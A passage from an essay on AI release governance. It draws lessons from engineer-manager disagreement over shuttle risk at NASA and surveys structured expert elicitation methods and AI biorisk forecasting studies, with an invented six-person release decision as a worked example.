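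Disagreement within a single role is better documented. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were all Anthropic researchers who thought AI might cause human extinction. Coxon concluded that he should leave and urged other researchers to consider doing the same, while Hubinger and Marks stayed, so a company could not have relied on one researcher to speak for the rest.

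## The Space Shuttle: engineers and managers with different estimates of failure

AI companies have not published their engineers' and managers' estimates of the same risk side by side, but the physicist Richard Feynman collected some at NASA in 1986. On 28 January that year, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Feynman served on the presidential inquiry, known as the Rogers Commission. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management was right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

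### Where the numbers came from

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground staff could destroy it if it was about to fall on a city. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's two boosters had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for better designs and careful inspection, he estimated the risk of failure at about 1 in 100, which was high enough to justify the charges. Senior NASA officials told him it was 1 in 100,000.

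The officials argued that the record of uncrewed rockets didn't apply, because with a crew on board the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. If some managers were stating a goal while engineers were making a forecast, part of the thousandfold gap was a disagreement about what the number meant.

Feynman then checked whether the same gap existed for the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the engines and boosters, he asked to meet engineers without their managers, but managers came too. According to Feynman (1987), he asked each person to write down the probability that the engines would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. Judson Lovingood, a manager who had trained as an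 engineer, wrote "Cannot quantify" and described how NASA studied reliability. When Feynman pressed him for a number, he said he was 100% confident, then added "minus epsilon", a mathematician's term for a tiny amount. Feynman asked what epsilon was, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman listed more estimates for the engines in his appendix.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a flight to fail |
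|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers also disagreed with one another. Rocketdyne's engineers estimated a risk of failure ten times higher than NASA's managers did, but about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did, so a person's employer may have affected their estimate as much as their job did. Management's figure probably didn't come from a calculation, because it was the same for the engines alone as for the whole shuttle, which would mean that nothing else could fail.

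Only four people, including one manager, gave written answers, and they did so after the accident, when engineers may have been more pessimistic than before. Ullian's dispute with management is better evidence in this respect because it began before the accident. Feynman quotes the officials' argument from a NASA document dated February 1985.

Feynman also found that the engineers and managers responsible for the shuttle's flight software seemed to understand each other, and they didn't relax their standards from one flight to the next. A separate team tested the software the way a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious.

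### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the boosters in sections and sealed each joint with two rubber rings called O-rings. At ignition the joint opened slightly, and the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. On several flights, hot gas had eaten into the first ring or leaked past it. NASA had classified the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

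On 27 January, forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight were at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and that flight had the worst leak so far. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the used boosters and found black grease between the rings. He feared that colder, harder rubber would seal too slowly, and compared it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

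That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the problem by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Marshall's managers pointed out that another flight had leaked at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the leaks. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when the managers asked him to.

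Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. Under such a rule, he said, NASA might have to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

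Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not.

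Feynman thought this misused the idea of a safety margin. If a new bridge carries its normal load but a beam cracks a third of the way through, he wrote, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because its designers didn't intend the beam to crack at all.

When Thiokol came back on the line, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. The line had been on mute, so the NASA staff didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The launch director and three other senior officials later testified that they had not heard of any objection from Thiokol before the launch.

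Earlier that evening, Lovingood had suggested alerting the head of the shuttle programme and had told his own manager that they should not launch if Thiokol still objected. His later figure of 1 in 100,000 was for the engines, not the boosters, so he didn't contradict himself. But anyone who knew only that figure would have expected him to be more complacent.

### Who had to prove what

Before a launch, Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that Thiokol's staff instead tried that night to show that the boosters would fail, and that he noticed the reversal only days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly described the meeting the same way, but Hardy remembered it as a discussion much like those before many earlier flights.

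If the engineers had known that the chance of disaster was 10%, the usual rule would have stopped the launch. But if they had to prove that the boosters would fail, a 10% chance would have been weak evidence, because the shuttle would probably have survived. OpenAI's testers faced a milder version of this problem with GPT-4o, when they had only a sense that something was off and the other side had good test results.

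A similar reversal happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, told NASA that it could not assure that the launch was safe. If a contractor has to show that a launch is safe, that statement is an objection to launching. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not treat it as one, because Rockwell usually objected more plainly. The Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but it criticised NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. It made that criticism only about the ice, which did not cause the accident. The evidence of a reversal over the O-rings is the testimony of Lund and Boisjoly.

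### Did NASA's managers knowingly gamble?

Feynman offered two explanations for management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. Managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming in, or they may have sincerely believed it, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers. In 1987 he combined the two into a theory that senior managers avoided hearing about problems so they could make optimistic promises to Congress with a clear conscience. He admitted that many people had told him the theory was wrong.

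He also compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Each time a damaged seal survived a flight, officials treated this as evidence that they could safely accept similar damage.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concludes in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that the managers broke no rules in deciding to launch, and that actions the Commission had treated as violations followed NASA's procedures. When she first read the Commission's report, she thought the case looked like misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers", as she says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after studying the archives, including more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents.

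She calls what happened the *normalisation of deviance*. When a booster came back damaged, engineers and managers first treated the damage as a new risk. They analysed it, found a local cause, fixed that cause or showed that the seal could tolerate the damage, and declared the risk acceptable. The next few flights often had no damage, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When worse damage appeared, they judged it against the level they had already accepted. Each step looked reasonable, and the engineers took part in every one.

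Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody broke the pattern. Staff worked in a culture that valued rigorous numbers, the launch schedule and correct procedure, and following every procedure reassured them that their conclusions were sound. Senior officials oversaw a machine with 60 million parts, and most of what they knew about the boosters came from the booster team.

The same habits affected the last meeting. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA's managers found errors that undermined the argument. According to Vaughan, all but one of the engineers expected more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe, and the one who feared a catastrophe said nothing during the teleconference because he didn't think it was his place to speak. The engineers had the data to plot temperature against damage for every launch but had not done so. After the accident, two investigators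 who weren't engineers made that chart and found a clear relationship.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as denying that anyone was playing Russian roulette. She and Feynman disagree less than this suggests, because he also thought officials had "fooled themselves" and had gradually relaxed their criteria, with arguments that seemed logical. They differ mainly over whether managers were the problem. Vaughan better explains why engineers kept approving flights with damaged seals, as Boisjoly himself had done while conditions stayed within past experience. Feynman better explains the different estimates of failure, since engineers and managers shared the culture Vaughan describes, yet most of the engineers he asked put the risk far above 1 in 100,000.

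### Two remedies

If managers were deceiving Congress or themselves, the remedy is to make them face the engineers' estimates. Feynman wanted NASA to give the public and the astronauts honest figures, and to propose only schedules it could realistically meet, even if the government withdrew its support. Someone who thought the managers had knowingly gambled might also want to punish them.

Vaughan accepts punishment as a way of holding people responsible, but she argues that it doesn't remove the cause. A new manager with the same budget, schedule and habits would probably make the same decisions. She suggests making senior leaders match their goals to their resources, and bringing in outside inspectors who have not learned to see the damage as normal. She adds that in unfamiliar conditions, decision-makers should accept the intuitive judgement of the people closest to the hardware, even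 without the numbers they would require to support a launch.

Comparing engineers' and managers' estimates before a decision would expose the gap that Feynman found. It would help much less with the problem Vaughan describes, because a group that has come to accept growing damage can agree on a failure estimate that is far too low.

### What NASA changed, and what it learned later

NASA redesigned the booster joint and slowly adopted *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts estimate how often each part fails and combine the results into an estimate for the whole vehicle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) wrote that these methods had only recently gained acceptance at NASA. According to FlightGlobal, NASA's internal estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 120 by the mid-1990s. This was close to the estimate the engineers had given Feynman.

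A better estimate of the risk did not prevent the loss of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers who wanted photographs of the wing again had to prove that there was a danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. The publisher of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015) likewise describes the decision process before the loss of Columbia as similar to the one Vaughan had studied.

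NASA raised its estimate of the shuttle's danger after the Columbia accident, and a spokesman attributed the change to a better understanding of the shuttle. By July 2005, NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 113 flights, or 1 in 57, according to The New York Times (2005).

In 2011, NASA used what it had learned in 30 years of shuttle flights to estimate how dangerous the early ones had been. According to collectSPACE, it put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, ending with the Challenger accident. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over those 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents made those causes obvious.

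By this estimate, the engineers' 1 in 100 was also about ten times too optimistic, which supports Vaughan's view that the problem was not confined to managers. But the retrospective figures also come from a model. They imply that NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a disaster, so either NASA was lucky or the model overstates the early risk. High early risk is at least plausible. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, note that new rockets have failed much more often than risk assessments predicted, because analysts usually model a mature vehicle with its early faults already fixed.

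### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies estimating the risk of a catastrophe lack two advantages NASA had, a flight record and agreement on what counted as losing a shuttle. Ullian could count nearly 2,900 rocket flights, but no company has thousands of comparable releases, and each new model differs from the last in important ways. If a model helps someone plan an attack, the harm may come months later, and investigators may never establish how much the model contributed.

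Before the accident, even NASA's flight record gave little evidence about which estimate was right. NASA had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely if the true risk was the engineers' 1 in 100, and almost a 100% chance if it was management's 1 in 100,000, so the successes were consistent with both. The loss on the 25th flight favored the engineers' estimate, under which the chance of at least one loss by then was 22%, compared with about 1 in 4,000 under management's. An evaluator and a manager at an AI company could disagree by just as much, and the company could release models for years without learning who was right.

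## Asking people for their standards before release

A company doesn't have to wait for a disaster to learn how far apart its staff are. It can ask them, as Feynman did at NASA, but before the launch instead of after the accident. Since the 1960s, researchers have developed structured procedures for getting probabilities and judgements from people, which they call *expert elicitation*. (AI companies use a similar phrase, capability elicitation, for getting a model to show its full ability.)

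Most of these procedures are for estimating facts, such as how likely an attack is, so a company would have to add questions about risk tolerance and the burden of proof.

### Delphi rounds

In a *Delphi* study, people answer the same questions separately, read one another's anonymous answers, and then answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on automating the method, traces it to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963 and lists its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior evaluator can contradict a vice president, who can then change her mind without embarrassment.

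*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a modified Delphi to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how many attackers there would be, how often each would try in a year, how likely an attempt was to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. They gave estimates for AI models of different ability, as measured by two hacking tests, then discussed their differences and answered again.

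Multiplying the four numbers gives the expected damage. If 100 attackers each try 10 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $50 million a year. Two experts who differ by a factor of two on every number, in the same direction, will reach totals that differ by a factor of 16. If they only discussed whether the total was acceptable, they might never find out why they disagreed.

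Murray and colleagues found that the experts' answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than for the probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The answers also varied more as the test tasks became harder, so the experts agreed least about the most capable models, which are the hardest to make release decisions about.

The team also had language models play experts and make estimates for nine kinds of attack, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the human experts', but they usually expected AI to add less to the number and cost of attacks, and they were less uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says researchers are interested in such substitutes because few people know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur, and consulting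 them is expensive. A simulated panel might help a company estimate a risk, but it can't show what the company's own staff mean by "safe enough".

The estimates implied that the AI of the time already increased the risk in seven of the nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues still advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Most of the attacks haven't happened, so nobody could score the answers. A Delphi panel can also converge on a wrong answer, because people may change their answers just to match the group.

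### The IDEA protocol

Murray's team took its procedure from a version of Delphi called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", according to the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

1. Each person studies the question alone and gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and then a best guess. The extremes come first so that people don't settle on a best guess and build a narrow range around it.
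2. An organiser shows everyone the answers, labelled with codenames.
3. The group discusses why the answers differ. The purpose is to share evidence and find out whether people read the question differently, not to reach agreement.
4. Each person gives a second private answer, and the organiser averages the results.

When estimating quantities, people also say how sure they are that their range contains the true value. The organiser then widens or narrows the ranges so that they all have the same confidence level. If *B* is the best guess, *L* the lowest estimate, *C* the person's confidence and *S* the standard confidence, the new lower limit is *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*, and the upper limit is calculated the same way. Suppose an evaluator expects outsiders to find 10 jailbreaks, with a range of 6 to 20, and is 60% sure of the range. At 80% confidence, the range becomes about 4.7 to 23.3.

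Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried this with 76 people and 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. For one question, participants estimated the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would count in a two-minute tow along a particular reef. In one group, described in the practical guide, the first answers averaged 10.16, although all but one member had guessed 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the group's average fell to 0.32, compared with the surveyors' actual average of 0.14.

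Neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate on the reef questions, and the most accurate participants were not those their peers had recommended. A company that asks only its most senior staff may therefore miss good estimates. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering twice.

IDEA has also done well on questions closer to an evaluator's work. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle, Smith and colleagues had five groups of five people judge whether 25 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The organisers already knew the outcomes. The groups spent about half an hour on each finding, split between private study and discussion. The average judgement was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. After discussion,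 254 individual judgements improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same.

Discussion therefore improved people's answers about twice as often as it made them worse. IDEA is also meant only for questions of fact, and Hemming and Burgman's guide excludes value judgements. This exclusion makes sense because averaging one person's risk tolerance of 1 in 1,000 with another's of 1 in 10,000 produces a standard that neither of them holds.

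### Cooke's classical model

IDEA normally gives everyone's answer the same weight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) point out in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that this assumes differences in experts' performance are just luck. Roger Cooke's *classical model* first tests the experts on calibration questions, which come from the same field as the main questions and have answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

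Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that two scores determine the weight of each expert's opinion. One measures how well the expert's stated uncertainty matches the true answers, and the other measures how informative their estimates are, so experts can't earn a high weight just by giving enormous ranges. Suppose an expert answers 20 calibration questions with ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the truth. About two ranges should miss. If ten miss, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would miss ten or more only about once in 140,000 tries. That expert's other answers then get very little weight, however senior the expert is.

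Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Their *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies. That result overstates the method's advantage because the researchers scored the weighted answers on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Researchers can rarely check the weights against later outcomes.

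*Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* describes a stricter check in a study of whether two species of invasive carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie. On questions that were not used to set the weights, the weighted answers did somewhat worse than before but still beat an unweighted average.

An AI company would struggle to write suitable calibration questions. It could ask how many hours outsiders will need to find a jailbreak, or what a model will score on a new test, and learn the answers within weeks. But someone who forecasts test scores well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether terrorists would use the model. Weighting also conflicts with the aim of finding private theories. If a badly calibrated manager makes the release decision, the company needs to know what that manager believes, even if the method would give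 it no weight.

### The noise audit

In a *noise audit*, colleagues judge the same case independently, and the organiser measures how far apart their judgments are. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran one at an insurance company, and his account appears in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). He gave about 50 specialists realistic, routine cases and asked them to price each one. For any two people, he divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two. If one sets a premium of $8,000 and the other $14,000, the difference is $6,000 and the average is $11,000, so they differ by 55%.

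That was also the median difference between the company's underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. It was 43% for the staff who decided how much to pay on claims. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10%. These companies had presumably never noticed the problem because they seldom gave the same case to two people.

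*Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* (Ewen, Canessa and colleagues, 2026) combined a noise audit with IDEA to assess the disease risks of releasing captive birds. The sihek, a kingfisher from Guam, survives only in captivity, and conservationists wanted to release some on a remote Pacific atoll. Seven experts estimated the chance that the birds would carry each of seven pathogens there, and the consequences if they did. Their best guesses differed by an average of 94% for the pathogen they agreed about most and 151% for the one they agreed about least.

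After discussion, the experts' disagreement rose in nine of the 20 sets of estimates, fell in seven and stayed the same in four. Ewen and colleagues think the experts understood the questions but had different ideas of how the diseases would behave. In the reef study, by contrast, some of the largest changes came from people who had misread a question. A company can't easily tell which kind of disagreement it has before people discuss it. The conservation project went ahead despite the uncertainty.

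Kahneman's measure can't exceed 200%, so it barely separates large disagreements about very small probabilities. Estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 differ by 196%, while 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 differ by almost 200%. For AI risks it would be clearer to report the ratio between the estimates, which is 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

An AI company could run an audit with old releases by removing each model's name from its test results and asking each person whether they would release the model. Using several models would help explain why people disagree. If one evaluator is stricter than her colleagues about every model, the difference is what *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on cancer treatment, calls *level noise*. If she is stricter only about models that are good at biology, the difference is *pattern noise*, and she may know something about biology that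 her colleagues don't.

*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that differences between individual assessors mattered much more than the biases it measured, and it recommends routine noise audits for important scientific evaluations. But an audit can't show who is right, and if everybody makes the same mistake, as Vaughan thinks happened at NASA, it will find no noise.

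### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Two studies of biological risk provide a rare chance to compare experts' forecasts about AI with what happened. The first, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. It asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities.

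In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. By their own reasoning, the experts should have given a risk about five times higher.

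The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but expected it to fall back to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

The second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's forecasts of the result of an experiment that the nonprofit Active Site ran in 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models, several of which had their biological safeguards removed.

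| | Novices with the internet only | Novices with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed all three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual shares amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the experiment couldn't rule out a modest benefit from AI. The typical forecast of 27% still looks much too high, because even allowing for chance, the true figure was probably below about 13%. The virologists had the most relevant knowledge and the least accurate median forecasts, though their group was too small to show that they are worse forecasters in general.

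In these studies, experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory, so the results don't show that experts are generally too worried or too relaxed. Anthropic's advisers disagree about tacit knowledge, and the laboratory experiment supports the view that practical skill is a real barrier, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

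In the second study, the forecasters disagreed widely about the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 people learned the result of the experiment, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower.

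Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk given hypothetical results from a repeat of the experiment. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with AI. Such answers are useful because people give them before they have any reason to explain a result away.

People don't always revise their estimates as they said they would, however. The first group had said that the risk would rise to 1.5% if a model matched the best virologists. The second group made its forecasts after o3 had reached that level, but its median was still 0.3%. The groups were not identical and the questions differed slightly, so this doesn't prove inconsistency. A company would be wise to ask the same people again when the real result arrives.

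### An invented example: six people judge one model

In this invented example, a company is preparing to release a model. Its safety framework requires a second misuse filter for any model that gives novices "significant help" in making a known biological weapon. Two engineers, two evaluators and two policy staff read the same test results and answer five questions separately:

1. In your own words, what counts as significant help?
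2. Suppose we release the model with the second filter. What is the chance that this release causes an attack within a year that kills at least 1,000 people?
3. What is the highest chance you would accept, given the benefits?
4. What result would change your mind?
5. If the evidence is unclear, should we release the model or hold it?

The company has told them that the evidence counts as unclear for anyone whose answer to the third question falls within their range for the second.

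| | "Significant help" means more than | Chance of an attack: best guess (range) | Highest acceptable chance | What would change their mind | If unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, engineer | a search engine gives | 0.02% (0.005–0.05%) | 0.1% | A jailbreak found within a day | Release |
| Jonas, engineer | rival chatbots give | 0.02% (0.005–0.05%) | 0.1% | A large lead over rival chatbots | Release |
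| Kavya, evaluator | a search engine gives | 0.5% (0.2–2%) | 0.1% | Novices doing no better with the model in a laboratory | Hold |
| Liam, evaluator | a search engine gives | 0.04% (0.02–0.1%) | 0.01% | No test; he wants stronger filters | Hold |
| Mei, policy | a search engine gives | 0.04% (0.01–0.2%) | 0.1% | Any result that narrows her range | Hold |
| Noor, policy | a search engine gives | 1% (0.5–3%) | 0.1% | Lower results from an outside tester | Hold |

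Based on these answers, two people would release the model and four would hold it. A single combined estimate would be misleading, because the mean (0.27%) is above the limit that five of the six people gave and the median (0.04%) is below it.

They then see the answers under codenames and discuss them. Noor realises that she has counted the danger from every chatbot on the market, when the question was only about this release. She changes her estimate to 0.03%, with a range of 0.01% to 0.08%. Kavya learns of the engineers' latest results for the second filter and lowers her estimate to 0.3%, with a range of 0.15% to 1%. Ines learns of a jailbreak that Kavya's team found after a week's work and raises hers to 0.04%, with a range of 0.01% to 0.2%.

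The vote is now three to three, and what remains is easier to sort.

| Mismatch | Who disagrees after the discussion | What the discussion did |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the threshold | Jonas thinks the model is below it, so the second filter is optional; the others think it is compulsory | Revealed the two readings, but the framework's text supports both |
| Estimate of the risk | Kavya says 0.3% and Ines 0.04% | Reduced the gap from 25-fold to about 8-fold |
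| Risk tolerance | Liam and Mei both estimate 0.04%, but he would accept 0.01% and she would accept 0.1% | Nothing |
| Burden of proof | Ines and Mei now give the same estimate, range and limit, but Ines would release and Mei would hold | Nothing |

Of the two evaluators, only Liam accepts less risk than the engineers do. Kavya accepts exactly as much as they do but thinks the model is riskier. Both evaluators would hold back the model, so counting decisions by role would make it look as if both had a stricter standard than the engineers.

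The company is also waiting for the result of a laboratory trial in which 5% of novices without the model are expected to succeed. Before seeing the result, everyone writes down what they would believe afterward. Here are three people's best guesses.

| If this share of novices succeed with the model | 5% | 15% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Kavya | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% |
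| Liam | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Kavya adds that a result of 5% would bring her whole range below 0.1%, so she would vote to release. Mei says the same. Whatever the trial found, Jonas would release the model and Liam would hold it. The company therefore knows that waiting for the trial could change two votes, and that persuading Liam would take stronger filters.

These answers can also be used to check each person's reasoning. Suppose Kavya gives the three results chances of 50%, 35% and 15%. Her weighted average is 0.5 × 0.05% + 0.35 × 0.3% + 0.15 × 1%, or 0.28%, close to her current estimate of 0.3%. If the average had been 0.1%, she would already expect the trial to lower her estimate, and should have lowered it before seeing the result.

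A dated record of such answers would also make it harder to change a threshold unnoticed. For instance, it would have shown whether Anthropic changed its virology alarm level before or after learning Opus 4.6's result.

### False precision

An estimate of 0.04% looks more precise than these six people's knowledge justifies. Someone may copy it into a presentation without the range, and a director may treat it as a measurement. Murray and colleagues' warning about their own numbers applies even more strongly to estimates that six employees made in an afternoon.

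Replacing the numbers with words would only hide the problem. Ewen and colleagues argue that verbal risk ratings contain hidden value judgements, because a person who calls a risk "low" has combined how likely it is with how much it matters to them. Answers such as "1 in 1,000" or "1 in 10,000" would look less exact than decimals and would still show that Liam's and Mei's limits are ten times apart. The company should keep the individual answers and ranges, and not give the board a single average.

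### Bosses and lawyers

Employees may give the answer their boss wants, especially when a launch date is already public. Codenames help, but people in a group of six can often recognise a colleague's arguments. It would be safer if someone outside the launch team ran the exercise and managers answered privately like everyone else. The organiser should also use neutral wording and ask everyone the same follow-up questions, to avoid two of the faults METR found in Anthropic's survey.

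Legal *discovery*, which lets each side in an American lawsuit demand relevant internal documents from the other, is a harder problem. An employee who imagines a lawyer reading her estimate of 1% aloud in court may write 0.1% instead, or ask to discuss it by phone. Hemming and Burgman's guide recommends codenames, encrypted folders and a fixed limit on how long organisers keep the data. These measures protect individuals better than they protect the company, which generally can't delete relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.

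Involving the company's lawyers from the start may keep some of the discussion confidential, but it could make the answers harder to share with outside evaluators. No arrangement removes the problem completely, but the company can reduce it by asking separately about the meaning of the threshold and the burden of proof, since those answers are less embarrassing than a written probability of mass death. They would also show that the company had taken the question seriously, which might help it in court.

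### Too little time before launch

A full IDEA exercise takes too long for many releases. Hemming and Burgman's guide allows two weeks to four months to prepare, then two to six weeks to collect answers to 20 or 30 questions. The reef study took five weeks, though its organisers thought a two-day workshop could have replaced most of that.

Five questions take much less time. Wintle's groups spent about half an hour on each finding, including the discussion, so six people could probably finish in an afternoon if somebody had prepared the material. Most of the questions don't depend on the new model, so staff can restate the threshold, give their risk tolerance and choose a rule for unclear evidence months earlier, without the pressure of a launch date. Only the estimate and the results that would change it have to wait for the tests.

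### Events without precedent

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and experts can be badly wrong even about ordinary research in their own field. Wintle and colleagues mention a study in which experts forecast whether five cancer findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. The experts predicted success in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the findings held up by the usual statistical test.

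Accuracy on related questions may not help much in deciding whose risk estimates to trust. In the second biology study, the 15 people who had most accurately forecast the laboratory experiment put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The difference is small next to the 200-fold range, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

A company therefore can't use these estimates to show that a release is safe, but it can use them to find disagreements, even if nobody is well calibrated. Liam and Mei's limits would still be tenfold apart if the true risk were 1%. But in that case five of the six would have been far too optimistic about the model, even Kavya's highest estimate would only just have reached 1%, and comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

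## Settling on one standard before release

The six colleagues in the invented example finished with three votes for release and three against. They had already cleared up their misunderstandings, so more discussion would probably not have broken the tie. At Anthropic or OpenAI, the chief executive could decide, but would be applying another private theory. A company can also commit in advance to a numerical limit on risk, a written argument that reviewers can challenge, a rule about who may block a release, or a check by outsiders. None of these deals with all four kinds of mismatch.

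### Numerical risk limits

In several dangerous industries, regulators state how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In the US, the chance of a failure that prevents an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK, a nuclear plant's risk is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and "broadly acceptable" if that chance is below 1 in a million.

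Regulators derived the aviation figure from past accident rates. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that about 100 possible system failures could bring down an airliner, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. The 100 was arbitrary, but it gave engineers working on quite different systems the same target.

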